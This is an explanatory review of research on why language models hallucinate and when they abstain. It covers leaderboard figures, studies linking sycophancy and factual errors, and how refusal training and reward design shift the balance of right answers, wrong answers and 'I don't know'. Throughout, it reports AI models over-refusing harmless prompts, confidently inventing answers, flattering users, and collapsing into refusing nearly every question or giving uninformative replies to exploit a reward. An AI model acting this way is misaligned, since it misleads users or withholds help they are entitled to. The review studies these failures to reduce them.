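The leading commercial assistants have become much better at factual questions. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, at 44.

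The leaderboards give accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates, but any two of these are enough to work out the full split. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. Where accuracy isn't listed but the hallucination rate h is, and both h and the net score are fractions, the calculation is

accuracy = (net score + h) / (1 + h)

| Model and setting | Benchmark version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained |
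|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Original, September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The Astra row is based on the assumption that its reported 51% hallucination rate applies to the same setting as its net score. The Carbon row adds up to 101% because of rounding. When Artificial Analysis made version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy, so only rows from the same version are comparable.

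Between GPT-5 and Astra, wrong answers fell by about 30 points, while right answers rose by about 24 and partial answers and abstentions by about six. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from answering more questions correctly, as Yona and colleagues argued of earlier models. Google's Carbon, by contrast, limited its wrong answers by withholding a full answer on about nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about three in ten for Fable 5.1.

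Carbon's net score is 54 and Fable's is 46, but Fable gives more right answers. Fable would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon would score higher if the penalty were larger. Gemini 4 Argon, with a 4% hallucination rate, is even more cautious. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it answered at most about half the questions correctly and gave partial answers or abstained on about half or more.

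Small models can be this cautious too. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original benchmark, at 1%. Being so small, it presumably knew few of the answers and abstained on nearly all the other questions. All these models have been post-trained, yet they range from mostly guessing when they don't know the answer to almost never guessing. A general claim that post-training raises or lowers hallucination can't account for that range.

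The scores don't seem to depend on developers having seen the questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) already lists newer flagships from all three companies, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, released between 9 and 18 November.

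The same three shares are harder to calculate from system cards, the technical reports that companies publish with their models. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the model's system card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran the evaluations.

Some of the cards allow a rough test of the people-pleasing explanation because they compare successive models on both factual errors and eagerness to comply. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without a search engine. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, so at least half of the extra answers were wrong. Mythos 5.1 is also more willing to state a low-harm falsehood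 when a developer's instructions ask for one.

Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, improved markedly over Sonnet 4.6 on both hallucination and sycophancy, according to Anthropic's June 2026 card. In both cases the two faults changed together, which fits Gao and colleagues' idea that a single tendency to comply underlies them, although Anthropic changed much else between the two Sonnet models.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. On OpenAI's health questions, answers became about 12% shorter and the score fell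 from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder set.

If flattery and false statements came from the same tendency, reducing one should have reduced the other. Luna's results fit better with Fein and colleagues' evidence from reward models, in which rewarding agreement with the user and penalizing hedges looked like separate faults. But OpenAI changed the length of the answers along with their tone, and a shorter answer has less room for the details and qualifications that keep a statement accurate.

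## Whether training models to refuse harmful requests affects admissions of ignorance

Du and colleagues found that post-training builds most of a model's mechanism for safety refusals. Developers also teach models to admit ignorance during post-training, often in words very similar to those of a refusal. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "I'm sorry, but I don't have that information" begin the same way, so training a model to say one could easily affect how often it says the other.

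A model trained to refuse harmful requests could learn to decline only dangerous topics and answer every harmless question, whether or not it knows the answer. Training it to refuse more harmful requests would then leave it still rarely declining trivia questions, or declining them even less often.

The harm could also come from training models to stop refusing harmless requests. This training may discourage "I don't know" too, since that is another way of not answering a harmless request. Over-refusal and abstention would then both decrease, and wrong answers would increase.

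Alternatively, training a model to refuse harmful requests could make it more likely to decline in general. Over-refusal and abstention would then rise together. This would reduce hallucination, but a model that couldn't tell what it knew would withhold right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

### How an honest "I don't know" can count as over-refusal

Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a system for testing model safety, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program. The tester sends each prompt to the model, and a second language model judges whether the reply is a refusal. XSTest and OKTest are two widely used prompt sets. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that the safer models in OR-Bench's results also tended to refuse more harmless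 prompts.

Researchers differ in what they count as a refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) told their judge to mark down partial refusals and overly cautious answers as well. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched replies for phrases such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately" for one experiment. That search would flag "Unfortunately, I don't know" as a refusal.

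Suppose a harmless prompt asks who poisoned a minor medieval duke, and the model doesn't know. A judge that checks only for refusals, not accuracy, will mark the model down if it admits this and pass it if it invents a murderer. Used as a training reward, this score would encourage guessing even more than right-or-wrong scoring does. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 against an answer key, but always gets the full point from this judge.

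How much this matters depends on the prompts. Most assistants can explain how to kill a Python process, so they would rarely have reason to say "I don't know" when asked.

Tests of knowledge can also make honest abstention look like a fault. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a HalluLens result in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but "falsely refused" 56.77% of the answerable questions. Some of those refusals were probably justified, since the model wouldn't have known every answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) makes the opposite mistake with SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions, by reporting the refusal rate only on the unanswerable ones. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, as in the R-Tuning test of false premises.

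OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. A judge that passes the invented murderer and fails "I don't know" reverses this order by ranking a wrong answer above no answer. But the ranking doesn't set how much lower a wrong answer should score than no answer, so it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

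Training can also leave out honesty even when developers aim for it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on two open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, describes how the developers first trained the larger model on answers that a judge model had scored for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. In the next round, which included both models, the judge scored only helpfulness because the four scores were highly correlated. Even highly correlated scores can differ on some answers, such as a confident falsehood that looks helpful. The developers then trained the smaller model to follow a written charter, using only prompts about safety. This stage gave the model little practice on ordinary factual questions, regardless of any guidance the charter contains on admitting ignorance.

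### Refusals that attach to words

There is some evidence that safety training ties refusals to dangerous-sounding words. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the harmful requests the same and varied the replies. In one version, each reply opened with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gave the reason for refusing, while in another it gave only the reason.

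After training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts if its training replies included the stock refusal, and 71% if they gave only reasons. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 49% and 75%. Leaving out the refusal did little to reduce safety, since neither model complied with more than 6% of the harmful requests on either of two test sets.

The wording of the refusal was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason instead, Llama answered 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 55% when they used 15 differently worded refusals. Repeating any fixed opening seems to make a model more likely to react to superficial features of a request.

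They also tried adding the stock refusal only when a request contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, compared with 88% when no reply had a stock refusal. Its answers to prompts about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. The effect was smaller for other words. With 50 prompts per word, the drop for "kill" was only three prompts, and most of the drop for "money" also appeared when the refusal was attached to a different word.

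If models learn to refuse in response to words like these, nothing in a question about PGGB would prompt them to decline. But they may answer it because they never learned to abstain on unfamiliar abbreviations, rather than because of safety training. Kim and Kim didn't test questions that the models couldn't answer, so there is no direct evidence that this kind of learning reduces abstention.

### What safety refusals and abstentions share

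Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions to compare safety refusals with abstentions directly. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. The model should decline if the person is fictional, because there is no number to find, or if the person is real and the number is private, to protect them. Each of these two questions has a similar counterpart that the model can safely answer.

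The researchers tested three assistants, along with versions they had trained further to decline for both reasons. For each reason, they measured how the model's internal activity differed between questions it should decline and matching ones it should answer. The two differences were similar in all six models, with peak similarity between 0.70 and 0.79, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

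A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from this activity also distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on the unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a mechanism common to both cases first leads the model to decline, and that the reason for declining is determined only later.

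The choice of questions may exaggerate the overlap. The topics include surveillance, forgery and malware, so a model might decline to look up a fictional person's phone number partly because the request sounds intrusive. The unanswerable questions also mostly concern things that don't exist or that nobody could verify. The overlap may be smaller when a model fails to recall a real fact about a familiar person, where abstention is harder.

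If refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance share a mechanism, training models to refuse could also make them admit ignorance more often. But training them not to over-refuse could make them admit ignorance less often, by weakening that mechanism. Gao and colleagues' idea of over-compliance also leaves both effects possible.

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse question of whether making a model more truthful affects its safety. They altered Llama 3 8B's internal activity to make it more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest change raised accuracy from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. A smaller change raised accuracy to 15.6% and unsafe replies to 2.2%. The researchers attribute the trade-off to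 parts of the model that contribute to both false answers and refusals.

This is weak evidence about abstention, because the main experiments measured whether answers were right, not whether the model admitted ignorance. Altering a running model so heavily can also disrupt it in many ways. The change may have made the model more likely to answer all kinds of questions, which would raise its score on some and make it less safe on others.

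One of the paper's examples supports this reading. The ordinary model refuses to answer a question about race and crime, while the "truthful" reply lists six crime rates and attributes them to the FBI. All six end in 44.6 or 44.9, which strongly suggests that the model made them up. If so, the safety refusal had been preventing a hallucination.

The trade-off also isn't inevitable. When Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions while protecting the features involved in refusal, it gave unsafe replies to 0.58% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than before, and its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.8% to 36.5%.

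### Safety training and factual questions

The most direct evidence comes from how Son and colleagues prepared their models. They fine-tuned the assistant versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on a safety dataset that taught them to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones that look harmful. They gave the same safety training to versions of the three models that they had first taught to decline questions beyond their knowledge.

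Each cell shows the percentage before and after safety training. The first three result columns cover TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and the last covers harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Model before safety training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original assistant | 63 → 49 | 20 → 19 | 17 → 32 | 26 → 12 |
| Qwen, original assistant | 45 → 39 | 30 → 21 | 25 → 40 | 35 → 20 |
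| Gemma, original assistant | 68 → 45 | 20 → 13 | 12 → 42 | 83 → 80 |
| Llama, taught to admit ignorance | 52 → 57 | 9 → 12 | 40 → 30 | 60 → 15 |
| Qwen, taught to admit ignorance | 44 → 45 | 11 → 12 | 45 → 44 | 55 → 18 |
| Gemma, taught to admit ignorance | 53 → 67 | 9 → 9 | 37 → 24 | 69 → 32 |

Safety training made all three original assistants decline many more factual questions, as one would expect if learning to refuse harmful requests also makes models decline other questions. Yet the assistants refused fewer harmless prompts on XSTest after this training, so reducing over-refusal doesn't have to reduce abstention.

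The extra caution often didn't target the questions the models were likely to get wrong. Gemma declined 30 more questions per hundred, giving 23 fewer right answers and 7 fewer wrong ones. About 78% of its original answers had been right, so declining at random would have had almost the same effect. Nearly all the answers Llama lost were right ones. Only Qwen lost more wrong answers than right ones. Llama and Gemma also did worse on a general knowledge exam after safety training, so some of the lost right answers may reflect damaged knowledge rather than needless caution.

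In the models that had already learned to admit ignorance, the same safety training had the opposite effect. On TriviaQA, Llama declined ten fewer questions in every hundred and gave three more wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a harder set, its wrong answers rose from 21% to 35%. We would expect this if training against over-refusal suppresses honest abstention. But Gemma's extra answers on TriviaQA were almost all correct, so the training had removed needless caution there, and on Natural Questions Gemma gave fewer wrong answers. Qwen barely changed on either set, so the evidence for suppression comes mainly from Llama.

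The safety data may have pushed each model towards its own typical rate of declining questions, whatever it had learned before. Llama ended up declining about 30% of the TriviaQA questions from either starting point, and Qwen about 40%, but Gemma doesn't fit this pattern.

The order of training also mattered. Models that received safety training first and were then taught to admit ignorance declined to answer 74% to 82% of Natural Questions, compared with 54% to 63% for models taught only to admit ignorance. The models with safety training first also refused 66% to 84% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The safety training seems to have made the later training on ignorance generalize much more broadly.

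The experiment can't fully separate the three possibilities, because the safety data combined refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Training one model on each part would show which part changed abstention. The results also group all refusals of factual questions together, so they don't show whether a model said it didn't know or said it couldn't help.

Some of the safety figures are also hard to reconcile with other work. Son and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B refused only 21% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues found unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of them. A reply can be safe without being a refusal, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

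Even if training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it decline other questions, it may not decline the ones where declining would help most. Cheang and colleagues found that teaching a model to decline when its answers had little connection to the subject generalized poorly to errors based on real associations.

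## What changes when abstaining is rewarded

If right-or-wrong rewards make models guess, changing the reward should make them abstain. Researchers can test this more easily than most claims about hallucination, because they can train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the reward.

The usual alternative is a three-valued reward, which gives c for a right answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong answer. Like a penalty for errors on a test, these values set a threshold for p, the model's probability of being right, above which answering pays better than abstaining:

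t = (a − w)/(c − w)

Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 put the threshold at 50%, and raising the middle value to 0.3 moves it to 65%.

### The same questions with different rewards

In *KARL*, researchers at Tsinghua University trained two small assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They compared a right-or-wrong reward, a fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1, and their own reward, which adapts to each question. The table gives the results on new questions from the same collection.

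| Training reward | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixed three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Adaptive | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

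The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention in both models and made both more accurate. Llama had rarely abstained before, so its gain in accuracy reduced its wrong answers by 12 points. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and its wrong answers rose by 18.5 points. So a reward that suppresses abstention doesn't always increase the error rate.

The three trained versions of each model differed mainly in their reward, so their results are strong evidence that rewards can control abstention. They don't explain why Llama abstained on only 6% of questions before this training. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers also reduced abstention to zero in both models, so training with right-or-wrong rewards isn't the only kind that has this effect.

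Under the adaptive reward, the model attempts each question eight times. A right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. An abstention gets 1 if none of the eight attempts is right, and −1 otherwise. For the first half of training, half of the questions use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward instead.

The researchers' claim that this reduces hallucination without losing accuracy is true relative to the original assistants. But Llama gave 13.6 fewer right answers per hundred questions, as well as 27 fewer wrong ones, than it did after training with the right-or-wrong reward.

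Part of the difference between the adaptive and fixed rewards probably comes from a lower threshold for answering. Suppose the other seven replies to a question all attempt an answer, each with probability p of being right. Abstaining then earns 1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and answering earns 1 with probability p. Answering is better when p is above about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward, so we would expect more right answers and more wrong ones even if the model were no better at knowing when to abstain. If each error subtracts a point, the adaptive reward does slightly better than the fixed one for Llama, with a net score of 26.0 against 23.4, but worse for Qwen, at 2.1 against 6.8.

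### How a small reward can lead to total refusal

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents, models that look things up before they answer. The agents used Qwen2.5 7B and answered questions that require several Wikipedia searches. They earned a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no reward for refusing, an agent trained from scratch got 49% of the questions right.

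The researchers then added a reward of 0.05 for refusing. This sets the threshold at 5%, so the agent should still have attempted almost every question. Instead, it refused 99.9% of them and got none right.

The likely cause is the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It subtracts the average reward for a group of replies to the same question from each reply's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that reply.

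Suppose a model tries a question eight times, earning 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If seven replies are wrong and one abstains, the mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong answer about −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces the abstention, even if the model could have learned to answer the question.

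Making the reward for abstaining smaller doesn't help. In a group without a right answer, if wrong answers earn 0 and the abstention earns 0.05 instead of 1, the average and the standard deviation shrink in proportion, so the abstention still gets +2.65.

The 5% threshold only works when the group contains a right answer. With one right answer, six wrong ones and one refusal worth 0.05, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.64, the refusal −0.25 and each wrong answer −0.40. Training then discourages refusing, as the researchers intended. But a model that gets a question right 10% of the time will fail on all eight attempts in 43% of groups. As the model refuses more often, it makes fewer attempts, so right answers become rarer. Once all eight replies are refusals, they get the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the model stops learning.

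*KARL* calls this the "abstention trap". Only groups that mix abstentions with other replies directly affect how often a model abstains, and most of these mixed groups contained no right answer early in training. With updates on small batches of 64, the fixed three-valued reward soon led the model to abstain on everything.

A model that already gets many questions right is less likely to learn to refuse too often. When Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the search agent on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model, a refusal reward of 0.2 led it to refuse only 24% of questions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for refusing and 0 for a wrong answer. One of the models, MiMo-7B, already answered 36.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly. After one version of the training,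 it answered 43.3% correctly, and its wrong answers fell from 61.5% to 26.9%. The errors fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, before accuracy rose much, so the model apparently learned to abstain before it learned to answer better.

The opposite failure occurs when a model never abstains during training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies the model sometimes gives, so rewarding "I don't know" has no effect if the model never says it. In one *KARL* experiment, Llama was trained with only the right-or-wrong reward for the first half of training and stopped abstaining. When the researchers switched to the adaptive reward for the second half, abstention stayed at zero. A developer who adds a reward for abstaining late in training might conclude that rewards don't matter, when the reward failed because earlier training had eliminated the abstentions it could reinforce.

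The questions used in training matter too. When *KARL* trained Llama only on questions that the original model already got right about 90% of the time, the model had too few failures to learn from. It abstained on just 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

### The cost of caution

Zhang and colleagues varied the refusal reward for the agents that had started from worked examples. The table shows averages over three sets of questions. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and refusals that they report.

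| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Adaptive | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

A reward of 0.2 for abstaining removed 16.3 wrong answers and 6.4 right ones per hundred questions. Raising the reward from 0.6 to 0.8 removed only 0.8 more wrong answers and 1.2 more right ones, so the additional abstentions replaced right answers at least as often as wrong ones.

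The adaptive reward in the last row pays more for refusing hard questions than easy ones. Before this training, the researchers measured how often an agent got each question right, p, and set the basic reward for refusing at

1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting they call the "courage" factor. At γ = 0.2, refusing a question that the agent gets right half the time earns 0.13, while refusing one that it gets right 5% of the time earns 0.45. The reward also falls if the agent starts refusing more often than expected, which is a safeguard against collapse.

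The adaptive reward led to almost as few wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, with 4.1 more right answers per hundred. So about two thirds of the right answers lost under the fixed reward could have been kept by designing the reward differently. The comparison covers only one model, and the advantage was smaller when the researchers made the agent more cautious.

Another simple option in the same study was to include refusals in the worked examples. When refusals made up 10% of the examples, wrong answers fell from 47.0% to 36.6%, while right answers fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%, without any reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues treat this method as a failure because adding more refusals to the examples didn't make the agent refuse much more. But it is a good option for a developer who wants a modest reduction in errors with little loss of right answers.

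Some of the downside is unavoidable, because a model can't perfectly identify which questions it can answer correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Right answers earned 1 and wrong answers −1, while the reward for "I don't know" varied. The threshold in the table is calculated from these rewards.

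| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer. If a model with that accuracy couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all, its best policy would be to answer everything when the threshold is below 47% and nothing when it is above. Granite did almost exactly that, so its total refusal at 0.3 might be a sensible response to the reward, unlike the search agent's refusal at a threshold of 5%.

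Qwen was better at telling its right answers from its errors. At the highest reward for abstaining, it answered 59% of the questions and got about 82% of those right, compared with 67.5% before training, when it had to answer everything. But it gave far fewer right answers overall. A better reward can't recover right answers that the model can't tell from its errors. These percentages come from about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

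### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a reward with only two values, and abstaining earned as much as a right answer. Their training prompts came from real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. For each prompt, they collected web pages on the subject, and a second language model compared each reply with passages from those pages. A reply earned 0 if the second model found any contradiction and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" earned 1 because it contradicts nothing.

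They call this Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward and used it to train Qwen3-8B, an assistant that had already been post-trained. They tested the resulting model on PopQA's factual questions and GPQA's multiple-choice science questions. The first two columns are calculated from their reported error rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| Test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, after |
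|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 55.2% |
| GPQA | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% | 27.5% |

The model lost less than 15% of its right answers. The added abstentions on PopQA were well targeted. They removed 2 right answers per hundred questions, while the same number of abstentions made at random would have removed about 10. Training also hadn't erased the facts. When told to make its best guess, the model scored 20.6% on PopQA, compared with 20.2% before training.

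If abstaining earns as much as a right answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 100%, and the safest policy is to say nothing. The model kept answering because Chen and colleagues penalized it for drifting too far from the original model, which discouraged it from abandoning answers that already earned the full reward. When they weakened this penalty in a separate test, the model began to give very short, uninformative replies.

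The reward also improved longer answers, where a model has to decide repeatedly what to leave out. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped false claims.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same model with a reward from a language model that rated the overall quality of each reply. This roughly tests the people-pleasing explanation, with a model as the judge instead of people. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4% with this reward, but fell to 37.5% with the factual reward. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points. So rewarding apparent quality made long answers slightly less truthful, but most of the falsehoods were there before this training.

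### When the instruction to abstain disappears

In their short-answer tests, Chen and colleagues told the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. Jha and colleagues used prompts to tell theirs to answer only if certain. Ordinary users rarely include such instructions, so it matters whether the learned caution persists without them.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training a model with only half of the prompts saying that it could decline to answer. When they removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model no longer declined any of the unanswerable questions, so it had learned to decline only when given the instruction.

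Training may again have had no abstentions to reinforce. If the model never abstained on prompts without the instruction, the reward for abstaining could not affect its replies to them. A developer could address this by first using examples to teach the model to decline ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues instead recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer adds before the user's message.

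Their result comes from one experiment and doesn't apply to every model. For example, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions in Kalai and colleagues' tests without being told to. Still, their result means that high abstention rates in a laboratory test may not predict how an assistant would answer a question about PGGB asked without instructions.

### Changing only the prompt

If an instruction has this much influence, a developer might be able to reduce hallucination without retraining. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt with payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also instructed the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The payoffs appear only in the prompt and don't change the model's weights.

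The table compares this prompt with a plain question and with a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Each cell gives the percentages of PopQA questions that the model got right, got wrong and declined, calculated from the answer and error rates that Zong and colleagues report. Some cells add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" | I-CALM |
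|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 / 52 / 3 | 23 / 6 / 71 | 36 / 20 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 / 44 / 0 | 48 / 23 / 30 | 48 / 23 / 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 / 66 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 22 / 23 / 55 |

A simple instruction worked well for Gemini but made Llama decline to answer almost every question. I-CALM was more consistent. Per hundred questions, it led GPT-5 mini to give 32 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones, and Llama to give 43 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones.

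Zong and colleagues then made GPT-5 mini guess the answers to questions it had declined. With I-CALM, the model had declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. It therefore had some ability to identify answers that were likely to be wrong, but used that ability very little when asked a plain question.

The model doesn't seem to have calculated the best response to the payoffs, though. In a version of the prompt without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which puts the threshold above 99%. GPT-5 mini still got 42.5% of its attempted answers wrong, almost the same share as with a penalty of 1. Raising the announced payoff for abstaining had a much larger effect. The model's behavior apparently depended on the suggestion that abstaining is worth something, and much less on the size of the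 penalty.

Removing the request for a confidence score cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 25%, and the model withheld more answers that would have been correct. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore help it avoid unnecessary abstentions.

These results weaken the argument that models guess because they have no way to distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. The results don't show which part of training led the models to guess. A prompt can only use a model's existing ability to make this distinction, whereas training might improve it.

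### Rewarding accurate confidence

A three-valued reward builds one confidence threshold for answering into the model, but a user might want a guess about a film and only a near-certain answer about a medicine. If the model instead learned to state its confidence accurately, the developer or the user could choose the threshold later.

One way to reward this uses the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. Suppose a model states a confidence of q and its real chance of being right is p. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

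p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The average penalty is lowest when q equals p, so a model that is right 30% of the time scores best by assigning its answers 30% confidence. The score also rewards distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24, while one that assigns 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones has a penalty of zero.

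But if this penalty were the only training signal, a model could avoid it by giving false answers with a stated confidence of 0%. A developer would also need to reward right answers.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, used a simpler reward based on how often a model gives the same answer. Their models answered each question ten times and marked each answer "sure" or "unsure". The researchers then grouped answers with the same meaning. "Sure" earned the confidence reward if the answer's group had at least five members, and "unsure" earned it if the group had fewer. Right answers earned a separate reward.

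They trained Llama 3 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on others, counting "unsure" as an abstention. On TriviaQA, the original model got 68.4% right. It got 61.7% right after training with the confidence reward, compared with 26.3% after R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to mark answers it is likely to get wrong. A combined measure scored each method on keeping the original model's right answers and abstaining on questions the original got wrong. The confidence reward scored 70.8 out of 100 on this measure, against 49.5 for R-Tuning. On the dataset used for training, R-Tuning scored higher, at 79.0 against 74.3, so the advantage of the confidence reward was mainly that it carried over better to other datasets.

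However, a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. If it gives the same false birthday ten times out of ten, this reward trains it to say "sure". The extra reward for right answers encourages the model to find the correct date, but it doesn't penalise confidence in a false one. The method is therefore weakest on the errors that Cheang and colleagues found hardest to detect, where a familiar association leads the model to a false answer. A reward based on the Brier score would penalise confidence in false answers, but it requires correct answers to compare with the model's.

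### Whether users want an assistant that abstains

An objection to all these methods is that users may prefer an assistant that always answers, since they may not notice when an answer is wrong. A company whose assistant declined half of all questions about obscure subjects could lose users to a competitor whose assistant guessed. Developers might therefore have a commercial reason not to reduce hallucination, even if they knew how.

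Zhou and colleagues found that people slightly prefer plain statements to hedged ones, which gives this some support, but wrong answers had no consequences for the people making those comparisons. The same researchers' experiment on reliance suggests that people do use warnings.

Chen and colleagues found that their training hardly changed Qwen3-8B's win rate in a standard comparison of chat replies, which was 54.7% before training and 53.9% after. However, a language model judged the replies, and most prompts in a general chat test give a model little reason to abstain. None of these training experiments measured whether people were more satisfied with the cautious model or continued to use it.

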